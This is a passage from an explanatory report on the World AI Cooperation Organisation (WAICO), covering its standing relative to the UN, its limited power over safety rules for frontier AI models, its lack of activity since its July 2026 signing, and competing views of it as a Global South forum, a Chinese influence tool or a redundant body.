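Guterres's attendance did not make WAICO part of the UN or commit any other government to supporting it. WAICO would need an agreement with the UN, approved by the General Assembly, to become a UN specialised agency like the ITU. Guterres also attended the Belt and Road forums in Beijing in 2017, 2019 and 2023, and the initiative remained a Chinese programme.

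His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how closely the UN's staff should work with WAICO once it is running.

### Safety rules for the most advanced models

WAICO's agreement binds its member states, which can regulate companies that operate in their territory. No member has authority over how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains its models in the United States, so even a unanimous WAICO rule on training would not apply to that training.

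The main American developers let their own government test some of their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to evaluations before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024, according to Tanner and colleagues. In June, President Trump requested voluntary early access lasting up to 30 days. WAICO's members have no part in these arrangements.

The members could instead set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, as the EU does. But those other than China produce only about 9 per cent of world output, so a company might prefer to leave rather than redesign its most important product. OpenAI already does without customers in China, Russia, Iran and several other member states. A common rule would work better for cheap demands, such as publishing test results in local languages, than for expensive ones.

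WAICO could do more about Chinese models, whose developers answer to a member government. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so stricter testing before release would protect users everywhere, including in the West.

The other members probably could not impose such a rule on China. They could outvote China in the Council, but the decision might not be binding. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, though Russia's acceptance by decree suggests its government does not expect binding principles. WAICO's safety rules for Chinese companies will therefore probably be ones Beijing already wants.

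A Chinese body, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, expects WAICO to take on a more ambitious programme, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. WAICO would coordinate risk classes for large models and standards for algorithm transparency, and help members detect deepfakes and respond to AI attacks across borders. The agreement's wording on governance rules and AI risks is broad enough to cover all of this, but WAICO has not adopted the programme.

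The work on deepfakes and attacks would depend least on the United States. If criminals used the same cloned voice to defraud bank customers in Kenya and Indonesia, the two governments could warn each other and share the evidence, no matter which company had made the model. WAICO could also promote safety by limiting its matching service to suppliers whose systems had passed independent tests. That would give companies a commercial reason to pass the tests without a binding rule.

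Rules for the most powerful models need American agreement. The same Chinese institute says China and the United States could still cooperate on some subjects, including AI that could help people make biological weapons. The two countries' planned dialogue on AI is a more direct route to an agreement on the most powerful models than a WAICO decision.

### What WAICO has done since July 2026

As of early December 2026, WAICO had not publicly announced a head, staff, a budget, a Council meeting or a project of its own. Its only known progress is more signatures and the approvals in China and Russia.

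China has been active in the same field, but under its own name. At the Shanghai conference in July, its state planning agency published a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security. These documents might give WAICO ideas for projects, but they are not evidence that it has started work.

The organisation has been inactive partly because its Council cannot take decisions until the agreement is in force. The Council will then have to elect a chairperson, whose powers the agreement does not describe, and adopt its rules of procedure, financial regulations and scale of contributions. Less than five months had passed since the signing, which is not long for a new international organisation, although China's mediation body in Hong Kong opened in about that time.

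### An overdue forum, a Chinese instrument or a formality?

Supporters see WAICO as a forum that developing countries should have had earlier. Chen Zhimin, a vice president of Fudan University, told CGTN that it was a major step forward and would raise the world's capacity to govern AI. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, credits WAICO with giving the Global South more representation and a stronger voice.

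WAICO's supporters can fairly point out that the G7 countries designed their AI forums largely for themselves, and that the UN Dialogue offers no projects. Lesotho has a vote in WAICO and a claim on its help. Some support also came from outside China and its partners. A 2025 editorial in the scientific journal Nature, quoted in Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance*, argued that such a body was in every country's interest and that governments should join.

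But the editorial was about a proposed global body to coordinate AI regulation, and the organisation that emerged a year later includes neither the United States nor the EU. India's World does not expect any Western or strongly Western-aligned country to join. Lesotho's vote therefore gives it a say over what WAICO does, but not over the American companies whose products its citizens may use.

Critics see WAICO as a way to spread Chinese influence. SESEC compares its pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative. Caster warns that members would carry Chinese practices into other forums. This is the most persuasive version of the argument because it does not depend on WAICO ever passing a binding rule. Basu adds that wherever people use a Chinese language model, it might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest.

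But users can change an open model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. A small ministry may lack the skills to do this, but it could use a version someone else had retrained. WAICO's members also have formal votes, which participants in the Belt and Road Initiative never had.

The Belt and Road Initiative gives reason to doubt that membership leads to political loyalty. About 150 countries signed cooperation documents under it, and many of them still work closely with the United States. Basu thinks it unlikely that developing countries will fully adopt China's view of AI. He also wrote in May that they had not backed the institutions China proposed, but that is out of date now that the organisation has 38 founding members.

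A third group thinks WAICO will repeat other bodies' work or achieve little. The UN already has its capacity-building network, and in July the ITU helped launch a commission on closing the digital divide. That commission includes leaders from Kazakhstan and Togo, both WAICO members, and the heads of companies such as Nvidia and Amazon. Blablová's description of WAICO as a container for existing Chinese projects also supports this view.

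WAICO could be useful even if it duplicates existing programmes, because developing countries want far more training than any of those programmes offers. Even if it only brought existing programmes together, it could help if it gave small governments one office to apply to and a say in which projects came first. Asia Times called it real progress that WAICO went from proposal to signed agreement in a year, but thought it would be harder to deliver the promised training, centres and technology.

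For now, the evidence favours the sceptics, since WAICO has not yet delivered anything in its own name. Magliveras thinks that if few states ratify the agreement, the organisation's future will be in doubt and some members might consider leaving. They would have to give at least a year's notice and pay any contributions they owed.
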